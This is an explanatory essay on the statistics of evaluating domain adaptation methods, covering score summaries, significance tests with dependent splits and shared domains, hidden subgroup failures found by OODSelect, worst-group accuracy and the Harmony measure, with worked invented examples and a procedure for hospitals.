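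The strongest reason to use a mean is that it can estimate what a user cares about. If the pairs are a random sample of future deployments, and each deployment handles about the same number of inputs, the mean over pairs estimates the share of all inputs that the method will classify correctly. A company with hundreds of similar deployments would make the fewest mistakes with the highest-scoring method, even if it did badly in a few places. A hospital with one deployment faces much more risk, because that deployment could resemble a pair on which the method did badly.

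The 51 pairs are not a random sample, because Lalou and colleagues chose the datasets to cover a wide range of shifts. No formula for combining the scores can correct this, but a user can give more weight to the datasets that resemble their own. Random sampling is a more plausible assumption for pairs from a single dataset, such as the brain recordings, since the nine people may be reasonably typical of future users.

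### Matching the summary to the decision

| Decision | Suitable summary | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a default method for unknown data | Mean over datasets, with the number of datasets made worse | Linear optimal transport: 0.709, none made worse |
| Choose a method for more data of a known kind | Mean over the pairs in the most similar dataset | Brain recordings: CORAL, 0.62 |
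| Decide whether to pay for target labels | Gap that remains in points, with the total gain divided by the total gap | DeepJDOT on Office-31: 13 points remain, 0.27 closed |
| Decide whether to replace a classifier that already works | Number of pairs made worse and the largest loss | EntOT on brain recordings: one person loses 12 points |
| Build a product that has to work for each user | Number of users above the required accuracy, or a low percentile | CORAL: four of nine people reach 70% |

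The table omits average rank because each of these decisions depends on the size of the differences. Average rank is more useful when the scores have no common scale, such as when some datasets report accuracy and others report average error in minutes. In that case, the list of competing methods should stay fixed.

Computing more than one summary is worthwhile and takes seconds once the table exists. Among the methods with results on all eight datasets, linear optimal transport has the highest mean over datasets, the highest mean over pairs and the best published rank, so its standing hardly depends on which summary is used. The choice of summary matters a lot for CORAL and subspace alignment, and a developer choosing between those two would learn more from the dataset closest to their own than from any overall score.

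## Testing whether a difference between methods is real

One method can score higher than another by chance, because of how the data was randomly split. Lalou and colleagues therefore compare each adaptation method with the unadapted classifier on each dataset, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test uses one accuracy difference for every source-target pair and every outer split. With five splits, a dataset with two pairs gives 10 differences and a dataset with twelve pairs gives 60. A white cell in their main results table means the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

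### The Wilcoxon test step by step

1. For each pair and split, subtract the unadapted accuracy from the adapted accuracy.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, with 1 for the smallest. Tied differences share the average of their ranks.
3. Add up the ranks of the gains, then the ranks of the losses. Divide the ranks of any zero differences equally between the two sums.
4. Work out how often the smaller sum would be this small or smaller if each difference were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. This is the p-value.

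On Mushrooms, EntOT gains 15 points of accuracy on one pair and loses 10 on the other. Suppose every split shows roughly the same changes. The five losses take ranks 1 to 5, for a sum of 15, and the five gains take ranks 6 to 10, for a sum of 40. A smaller sum of 15 or less would occur by chance 23% of the time, so the result is not significant and the cell would be white, even though EntOT changed accuracy by at least 10 points on both pairs.

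### Why the values are not independent

Step 4 treats the signs of the differences as independent coin tosses. CORAL gains 8 points on each of the two digit pairs. If it gained on all five splits of both pairs, that would be ten gains out of ten, and the p-value would be 2/2¹⁰ = 0.002. If each pair is counted only once, there are two gains out of two, and the p-value is 2/2² = 0.5. The first p-value is correct only if each split is as informative as a new pair.

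Two random splits of an Amazon category share 1,280 of their 1,600 training reviews on average, so a method that does well on one split will probably do well on the next.

The pairs also overlap. The twelve Amazon pairs come from four categories, and books to kitchen shares at least one category with nine of the other eleven pairs. If a method happens to suit kitchen reviews, it may gain on all three pairs with kitchen as the target. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) describes the same problem in research on international conflict. A new leader in one country can change its relations with every other country, and an analysis that assumes the country pairs are independent counts that one event many times.

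The design effect gives a rough idea of how much information the repeated splits add. If n values come in clusters of m, and values in the same cluster have correlation r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent values. For Amazon, n is 60 and each pair is a cluster of five splits. With a correlation of 0.8, the 60 values are worth 60/(1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 14 independent ones. The 0.8 is an assumption, but even a correlation of 0.5 would leave only 20. The formula also treats the twelve pairs as independent of each other, so it still overstates the information in the Amazon results.

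### These pairs or new pairs

How much the dependence matters depends on whether the claim is that a method is better on these twelve pairs or that it would be better on new pairs of the same kind. Variation in the method's effect between pairs doesn't matter for the first claim, because the table contains all the pairs of interest. For the second, that variation is the main source of uncertainty.

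Suppose a method gains 1.5 points on average over the Amazon pairs. Its true effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and results for the same pair vary between splits with a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation between results from different splits of the same pair is then 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8.

| Claim or assumption | Standard error in points | Gain divided by standard error |
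|---|---|---|
| Better on these twelve pairs | 0.26 | 5.8 |
| All 60 values are independent | 0.58 | 2.6 |
| Better on new pairs, if the twelve pairs are independent | 1.18 | 1.3 |
| Better on pairs of new categories, allowing for shared ones | 1.65 | 0.9 |

A ratio above about 2 is significant at the 5% level. The gain is therefore clear on these pairs, but it could easily be due to which pairs were chosen, so it is weak evidence of a gain on new ones. The benchmark's test pools all 60 values, which gives a result between the two that is not correct for either these pairs or new ones.

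The last row comes from a model in which each difference is the sum of an overall gain, an effect of the source, an effect of the target, an effect of that particular combination, and noise from the split. With four categories, the variance of the average gain is

(σ²_source + σ²_target)/4 + σ²_combination/12 + σ²_split/60

The row is calculated for independent effects with variances of 4, 4, 8 and 4. The source and target terms are divided by 4, the number of categories, no matter how many pairs the builder makes from them.

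### Averaging the splits first

Lalou and colleagues use none of the remedies below, but their published accuracies are enough to try some of them. The simplest is to average each pair's accuracies over the five splits and run the significance test on those averages.

This works well for the brain recordings, because each pair comes from a different person and no two pairs share a domain. CORAL improves the score for eight of the nine people, and its change for the ninth rounds to zero. The p-value is 0.004 if that change is a small gain and 0.008 if it is a small loss, so CORAL's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance in which people took part.

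The drawback is that datasets with few pairs can no longer produce a significant result. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs, and with exactly six, all of them have to change in the same direction. Mushrooms, Phishing and the digits have only two pairs each. A benchmark can still report that a method gained on both, but two pairs are too few to support a general claim.

Averaging also lets us test methods that have only one split. Lalou and colleagues do not test the deep networks, which have too few splits for their test. But DeepJDOT gains on all six Office-31 pairs, so a test over pairs gives a p-value of 0.03. This p-value is still too optimistic, because the six pairs come from only three domains. Any two pairs share at least one domain, so they are not independent.

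### Correcting for overlapping splits

When a researcher is interested in one particular pair, the splits are the only repeated measurements. An ordinary paired t-test on J splits divides the average difference by s/√J, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, correct for the overlap with a larger standard error:

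t = average difference / (s × √(1/J + n_test/n_train))

where n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training examples. For five splits with 80% training data and 20% test data, the sum under the root rises from 0.20 to 0.45, which makes the standard error 1.5 times as large. Extra splits shrink 1/J but not the second term. Without the correction, a researcher could make almost any small difference significant by running enough splits.

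The uncorrected test is still in use. In *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) combine the predictions of eight language models with a method meant to withstand label shift. They test it on film reviews and on questions sorted by type, and create the shift by raising the share of the hardest class for the models. They make 20 random splits of each dataset, average over five test samples within each split, and run paired t-tests on the 20 differences.

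They train on 80% of the data and test on samples from another 10%, so the correction raises the sum under the square root from 0.05 to 0.175 and divides each t by about 1.9. On the film reviews, at a moderate shift, their method scores 42.5% and a competing method that trains for the worst case scores 42.0%, with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. The correction reduces the corresponding t from between 2.1 and 2.9 to between 1.1 and 1.5, so the difference is no longer significant. At the most severe shift, their method leads by 3.8 points and the published p-value is below 0.01. This result would still be significant if the original t was above 3.9, but the table doesn't include t.

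Cetinkaya and colleagues state that these tests measure variability across random splits of a fixed dataset. For two other datasets, they keep the trained model fixed and resample only the test examples, which doesn't measure how much the result would change with different training data.

### Testing over datasets

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, avoids both kinds of overlap by using one average difference per dataset. The sample size is then the number of datasets, and the splits only make each average more reliable. Demšar rejects counting individual splits as extra observations, because their training data overlap.

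In the main table of Lalou and colleagues, 17 adaptation methods have results on all eight real datasets, and linear optimal transport has the highest average accuracy among them. Its gains over the unadapted classifier on the eight datasets are 1, 1, 10, 23, 0, 4, 0 and 6 points. The Wilcoxon p-value is between 0.008 and 0.04, depending on the unrounded values of the two zeros. This is moderate evidence of a general advantage, if the eight datasets are typical of those a user will have.

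Linear optimal transport was the best of 17 methods, so its lead may be partly luck. Holm's procedure, which Demšar recommends as simple and powerful, allows for this. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. With 17 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.003. With eight datasets, the Wilcoxon test can't give a p-value below about 0.008, even for a method that wins on every one, so at least ten datasets would be needed.

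To compare many methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, followed by tests of individual methods. Among these 17 methods and the unadapted classifier, linear optimal transport has an average rank of 2.9 and the unadapted classifier 7.5. This difference of 4.6 would have to be about 8 to be significant after correction. *Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks? (2015)* advises correcting for the number of comparisons whichever test researchers use for each pair of methods. It favors Bayesian tests, including one designed for cross-validated results on several datasets.

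The benchmark's own tests have the same problem. The benchmark reports results for 153 combinations of adaptation method and real dataset and tests each at the 5% level. If no method had any effect, about eight would be significant by chance, and treating dependent values as independent would add more false positives. Cetinkaya and colleagues make 110 comparisons on their two label-shift datasets and state that they apply no correction for this.

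### Allowing for shared domains

Testing whether a method would work on new Amazon categories requires an analysis within Amazon that accounts for the categories the pairs share. A test over datasets can't show this. Statisticians have developed several methods for such data, but Lalou and colleagues don't apply any to their benchmark.

One way to test whether a difference between methods is real is to resample whole domains instead of single results. *The pigeonhole bootstrap (2007)* draws the rows and columns of a table separately, with replacement, and recalculates the average each time. Here the rows would be sources and the columns targets. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects (2018)* applies the method to people's responses to words, and explains that the number of copies of each result is the number of times its row was drawn multiplied by the number of times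 its column was drawn. If a draw includes books twice as a source and kitchen three times as a target, the result for books to kitchen counts six times.

*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order (2011)* cites Peter McCullagh's proof that no bootstrap can give exactly the right variance for data like these. Drawing sources and targets separately usually makes the estimated variance slightly too large, which is the safer error. For Amazon, the bigger problem is that four categories allow only 35 different draws of sources. The same categories also serve as targets, so drawing sources and targets separately ignores any link between how a category behaves as a source and as a target.

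Another option is to fit the model with source and target effects from the table above. It shows how much of the variation comes from each, but estimates that variation from only four categories. Even if the four source effects were known exactly and followed a normal distribution, an estimated standard deviation of 2 points would be compatible with a true value from 1.1 to 7.5.

Aronow and colleagues estimate the variance without assuming a particular model of the effects. Their estimate includes the products of the errors for every two pairs that share a member, and it also handles ordered pairs and repeated measurements. In their simulations, standard errors that allowed only for repeats of the same pair were far too small, so grouping the five splits of each Amazon pair is not enough. But their estimate needs about 50 to 100 members to be reliable, and 50 product categories would make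 2,450 ordered pairs.

A better analysis therefore can't make up for having only four categories. In the invented example, running ten splits instead of five would lower the standard error for new categories only from 1.65 points to 1.64. Using eight categories instead of four would lower it to 1.08, but there would then be 56 ordered pairs to run instead of 12.

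## Looking for failures inside a single pair

Testing a method on more product categories would show how much its effect varies between pairs. But the accuracy on one pair is also an average over target examples, which can differ from each other as much as the pairs do. A new classifier could label more kitchen reviews correctly than the old one and still do worse on the ones about knives.

### Accuracy on the line

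In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied how source and target accuracy are related across models. For each pair, they trained many models on the source, varying the architecture, the settings, the amount of training data and the training time. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out source data against its accuracy on the target. On many pairs, the points lay close to a straight line after they applied the probit transform to both accuracies.

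The probit of an accuracy a is Φ⁻¹(a), the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability a. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84.1% and 2 for 97.7%, so it spreads out the accuracies near 100%. If the line relating target probits to source probits passes through the origin with a slope of 0.7, a model with 84.1% accuracy on the source should get Φ(0.7) = 75.8% on the target, and one with 97.7% should get Φ(1.4) = 91.9%.

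The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed target accuracy that the line explains.

| Source and target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, to a new test set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013, to 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

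Miller and colleagues report several exceptions to this pattern. On the tumour images in Camelyon17, models with 95% source accuracy scored between about 50% and 95% on data from an unseen hospital.

Other researchers have often taken the upward slope of these lines as evidence that harmful spurious features are uncommon in practice, according to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Spurious features are misleading cues, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds, that predict the label in the source but not in the target. If models reached high source accuracy by relying on such cues, the best models on the source should do worse on the target, and the line should slope downwards. If this interpretation were right, developers could safely choose models by source accuracy alone.

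### Reversals that earlier studies missed

In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues presented counterexamples in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, more passes raised source accuracy slightly and lowered target accuracy. A second training method, which pushes models to rely on different features, made this inverse relationship much clearer.

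The reversal disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models trained for ten passes. Target accuracy differs so much between the networks that the smaller trend within each one is hard to see. They argue that earlier studies missed reversals by sampling too narrow a range of models.

Reversals appeared on four of five further datasets, including scientific abstracts split by date and the Waterbirds photographs. Waterbirds is weaker evidence about natural shifts because its creators deliberately reversed the link between bird and background in the test data.

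### How OODSelect works

Salaudeen and colleagues keep the models fixed and look for different target data, whereas Teney and colleagues looked for different models to test on fixed target data. An invented example with 800 daylight and 200 night photographs shows how a target average can hide a reversal.

| Model | Source | Daylight | Night | Whole target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 50% | 58% |
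| B | 80% | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 30% | 70% |

As source accuracy rises, accuracy on the whole target rises too, but accuracy on photographs taken at night falls. Without time-of-day labels, nobody could compute the fourth column directly.

OODSelect (the first three letters stand for "out of distribution") searches for such a subset without labels for the groups. It works as follows.

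1. Train N models on the source, measure their accuracy on held-out source data, and apply the probit transform. Call the resulting list x.
2. Run every model on all d target examples. Record the results in a matrix Z with N rows and d columns, where Z_ij is 1 if model i is right on example j and 0 otherwise.
3. Give each example a value s_j, which is 1 if it is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. With S examples in the subset, the accuracy of model i on it is a_i(s) = Σ_j Z_ij s_j / S.
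4. Find the subset of size S with the lowest correlation between x and Φ⁻¹(a(s)).

There are far too many subsets to check them all. Adding the best example one at a time isn't reliable either, because the effect of an example depends on which others are already in the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore let each s_j take any value between 0 and 1, and minimise

corr(x, Φ⁻¹(a(s))) + λ (S − Σ s_j)²

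The second term penalizes subsets that miss the chosen size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this term, the search could select only a handful of examples. Gradient descent can now adjust all the values together, but it may stop at a subset that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

A search like this can overfit to the models it uses, so Salaudeen and colleagues use 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose between versions of it, and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation they report.

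### What the search found

The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset. In Terra Incognita, the source contains wildlife photographs from three camera locations, and the target contains photographs from a fourth. In the chest X-ray dataset, models detect whether an image shows any abnormality. The source combines four collections, and the target is a fifth from a single institution. In PACS, the source contains photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the target contains sketches.

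The table compares the subset found by OODSelect with two control subsets of the same size, one random and one made up of the examples that the most models got wrong.

| Target | Examples selected | Whole target | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified | OODSelect, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.73 |
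| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| VLCS photographs | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,000 (16%) | 0.89 | −0.77 | 0.89 | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| PACS sketches | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

For the chest X-rays, a plot in the same paper instead shows a fall from 0.86 to −0.60, also for 55,000 examples. The reversal is much clearer in a smaller subset of 30,000 X-rays (42% of the target), where the ordinary and rank correlations are both −0.99.

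The random subsets keep the positive correlation, so using fewer examples isn't enough to reverse it. Comparing OODSelect's subsets with the most misclassified examples tests whether it simply finds the hard ones. It clearly does something else on the X-rays and the comments, where the hard examples keep a strong positive correlation. On VLCS, the correlations of −0.33 and −0.23 are too close to rule out that OODSelect is just finding hard examples, given published uncertainties of 0.16 and 0.18.

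For many of the smallest subsets, the correlation for the most misclassified examples is exactly 0, probably because every model gets all of these examples wrong, which leaves no differences between models to correlate. If so, a value of 0 is weak evidence about whether difficulty could produce a reversal.

The last column uses only the order of the models, so a few models with extreme accuracies can't dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions stay the same with ranks. This is true for the X-rays and the comments, but for hospital 5 and PACS the rank correlation is positive. In those two subsets, models that do better on the source still tend to do better on the target, and a minority of unusual models probably produce the negative figure. For Terra Incognita, the rank correlation is weak at 1,000 examples but reaches −0.54 at 1,500.

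### What the held-out models rule out

With only a few models, a researcher can easily find a reversal, meaning a subset of the target examples on which the less accurate model scores higher. Suppose model A gets 80% of 1,000 target examples right, model B gets 90%, and their mistakes are independent. Only A is right on about 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the examples. If the researcher selects those 80 or so examples, A scores 100% and B scores 0%.

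The held-out models guard against this. If mistakes were independent between models, a third model would do about as well on the 80 selected examples as on the rest, and the reversal would disappear. The reversal persists on the X-rays and the comments, so models with similar source accuracy must share some of their mistakes.

Many of the held-out models share an architecture family or pretraining data with the models used in the search. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the search with some families and tested the result on others. The reversal weakened but did not disappear. Their published example again uses the chest X-rays.

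The search uses every X-ray in the target, holding none out, and returns a list of images. It provides no rule for deciding whether a new patient belongs in the group. A hospital would need such a rule before it could act on the result, and would have to test the rule on patients whose X-rays were not used in the search.

The selected subsets don't contradict the original lines either. Miller and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of the data, that source and target accuracy follow a near-straight line if the direction of the shift is independent of the models being tested. They also note that the relationship can break down when someone who knows the models chooses the shift, and OODSelect selects examples using the models' results. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude in the conference abstract that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of example,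 which the evidence supports better than the preprint's "is often an artifact".

### How many examples are really affected

A subset that covers 77% of the X-rays doesn't show that better models do worse on most patients, because the search has to return a subset of a fixed size and can fill it with examples that make little difference. In this invented case, only the weaker model is right on 100 of the 1,000 target images, and both models are right on another 600. The weaker model would therefore score higher on a subset made of those 700 images, although the two models differ on only 100 of them.

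| Model | Source | 100 reversed images | 600 easy images | 300 other images | All 1,000 | 700 reversed or easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 100% | 50% | 81.0% | 94.3% |
| B | 90% | 40% | 100% | 80% | 88.0% | 91.4% |

The order reverses on a subset with 70% of the images, although only 10% of the images cause the reversal. The published correlations don't show how often this happens in the real data. It would help to publish the number of target examples that models with higher source accuracy are less likely to classify correctly.

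A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. It could be −0.99 whether accuracy on the subset fell from 80% to 50% as source accuracy rose or only from 80% to 79%.

In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article from MIT EECS, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best average model could be the worst for 6–75% of new data. These percentages match the sizes of the largest subsets where source accuracy and subset accuracy have a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, from 6% in PACS to 75% in the chest X-rays. But a negative correlation is a tendency across hundreds of models, and it doesn't imply that the best average model is the worst on the subset. With a correlation of −0.46, source accuracy explains only about 21% of the variation in subset accuracy. In PACS, models that rank higher on source accuracy even tend to rank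 higher on the subset.

### What causes the reversals

Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to spurious features, and one of their results fits this explanation. Across vision-language models, which can classify images without training on the source data, the correlation on the selected subsets was positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. This suggests that the reversal depends on what models learn from the source. However, they acknowledge that vision-language models may have seen these public datasets during pretraining.

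Wrong labels in the target would also produce a reversal. With two classes, a model that is right about 90% of patients agrees with about 10% of wrong labels, while a model that is right about 70% agrees with about 30%. Better models therefore score lower on the mislabelled examples, and the same happens with any held-out model. The comparison with the most misclassified examples doesn't rule out wrong labels. On the X-rays, it gives a correlation of −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified images, and one would expect a negative correlation if some of those images have wrong labels.

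Different labelling rules would have a similar effect. The X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines, so a borderline image could count as abnormal in the source and normal in the target. The better a model learns the source's rule, the more often it would be wrong on these images. This would be concept shift, and it would explain the effect without any shortcut in the images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can also be enough to reverse the correlation.

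Clinical records help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. The selected X-rays and the full target have almost the same share of images without findings (39% and 38%), so the subset isn't just one of the two classes. A category of less common conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, makes up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full target. Sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differ significantly between the two groups.

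Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that models with better overall performance do worse on patients with pleural conditions. But a condition can be more common in the subset OODSelect chose without causing accuracy there to fall as source accuracy rises. A direct test would check whether accuracy also falls across all target patients with a pleural condition, including those OODSelect did not choose.

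The other datasets mostly lack such records. For the photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues used language and vision models to describe what the selected images had in common. The descriptions for Terra Incognita included frost and motion blur, which are plausible for wildlife cameras. Those for VLCS included "x-ray or radiographic", which is unlikely for ordinary photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The team considers this approach promising but inconsistent.

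### Subgroups named in advance

Worst-group accuracy, which WILDS reports for some datasets, uses groups that researchers define before seeing any results. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) defines a group as a combination of a class and a spurious feature, such as cats with collars when most collars in the training data are on dogs. The paper's SpuCoSun dataset has four classes and 16 groups.

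| Training method on SpuCoSun | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.0% | 29.3% |
| Training with balanced groups | 79.1% | 69.9% |

The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so the rare groups hardly affect it. It therefore doesn't show that a classifier trained the ordinary way misclassifies more than two thirds of the examples in one group.

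Anyone can tell whether a new example belongs to a named group, and the group's accuracy is easy to interpret. A developer can measure it with a single model and no search. But someone has to think of the group and record the relevant information. If nobody noted which X-rays came from a portable scanner, a failure on those images would stay hidden.

OODSelect can find groups that nobody thought of, but it looks for examples on which models with higher source accuracy do worse, and accuracy on these examples need not be low. On the selected Camelyon17 images, every model still does better than chance. A group on which all models fail equally badly would matter a great deal to a hospital, but it doesn't fit OODSelect's selection criterion.

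The two approaches work best in sequence. A search can find a candidate group, and a person can then describe it in words and check on fresh data whether the described group has the problem.

### How evenly a score is spread

A developer with only one model can't look for reversals but can check whether the model's average score is typical of its scores on parts of the data. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a measure of this called Harmony. The paper studies 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models, so its results concern differences within a benchmark rather than a shift from source to target.

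They first divide the questions into groups on which the model's predicted probabilities are similar. Let group i contain a share w_i of the questions, let a_i be the accuracy on it, and let μ be the overall accuracy. Each of the k groups gets a value

p_i ∝ w_i exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²)

scaled so that the values add up to 1. Then

Harmony = −Σ p_i log p_i / log k

The bandwidth b is 1.4826 times the median distance of the group accuracies from their median, but at least 0.02. Harmony is 1 when all the p_i are equal and approaches 0 when one group has nearly all the weight. A group counts for less if it is small or its accuracy is far from the average.

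The formula can give surprising results, as these invented cases show.

| Groups | Average accuracy | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups, both 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Groups with 90% and 10% of the questions, both 80% | 80% | 0.47 |
| Two equal groups, 100% and 60% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Four equal groups, three at 80% and one at 40% | 70% | 0.79 |

In the second row, both groups' accuracies equal the average, but Harmony is low because one group is small. In the third, the accuracies differ by 40 points but are equally far from the average, so Harmony is 1. Harmony should therefore never replace the list of group sizes and accuracies. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also recommend using it alongside such a list.

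Their experiments with removing questions are useful regardless of the formula. They removed questions that were very similar to others, taking more from benchmarks with low Harmony. Accuracy changed little on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. Part of the difference may come from removing more questions where Harmony was low. But as with the mixtures of MNIST and USPS digits, changing only the mixture of questions can change a model's average.

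### A procedure for one pair and a few models

Most developers can't run OODSelect properly because it needs many models. On Camelyon17, Salaudeen and colleagues needed about 610 before adding another changed the correlation by less than 1%. Published benchmark tables that contain only accuracies can't substitute for running the models, because the search needs each model's result on each example.

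A hospital that has an old model, a new model and 1,000 labelled scans from the target can still do the following.

1. Before scoring the models, list the subgroups that matter, such as scanner types, age bands and diagnoses, and set a minimum size. With 100 scans, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points.
2. Split the labelled scans into two halves at random, keeping all the scans from one patient in the same half.
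3. In the first half, compare the models within each subgroup, using the scans on which exactly one of them is right. Suppose a subgroup has 200 scans, only the old model is right on 30, and only the new one is right on 12. The old model then leads by 9 points, with a standard error of about 3.2.
4. Search the same half for groups that the list missed. For example, train a small decision tree to predict from the patient records where the old model is right and the new one wrong. Write the result as a rule, such as "portable scanner and patient over 70".
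5. Ask a radiologist who can't see the predictions or the original labels to label a sample of these scans again. If many of the original labels were wrong, the new model may not have a problem.
6. Apply the rule to the second half without changing it. Report the accuracy of both models there, along with the number of subgroups examined.

If the old model still does better in the second half, the hospital can keep using it for those scans or have a radiologist check them. If it doesn't, the first result was probably chance, though if the group is small, the hospital may need more labelled scans to tell.

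Developers who use one of the datasets above can also test their models on the subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues released. These examples were selected without using the developers' models, so they allow a fair comparison of as few as two models.
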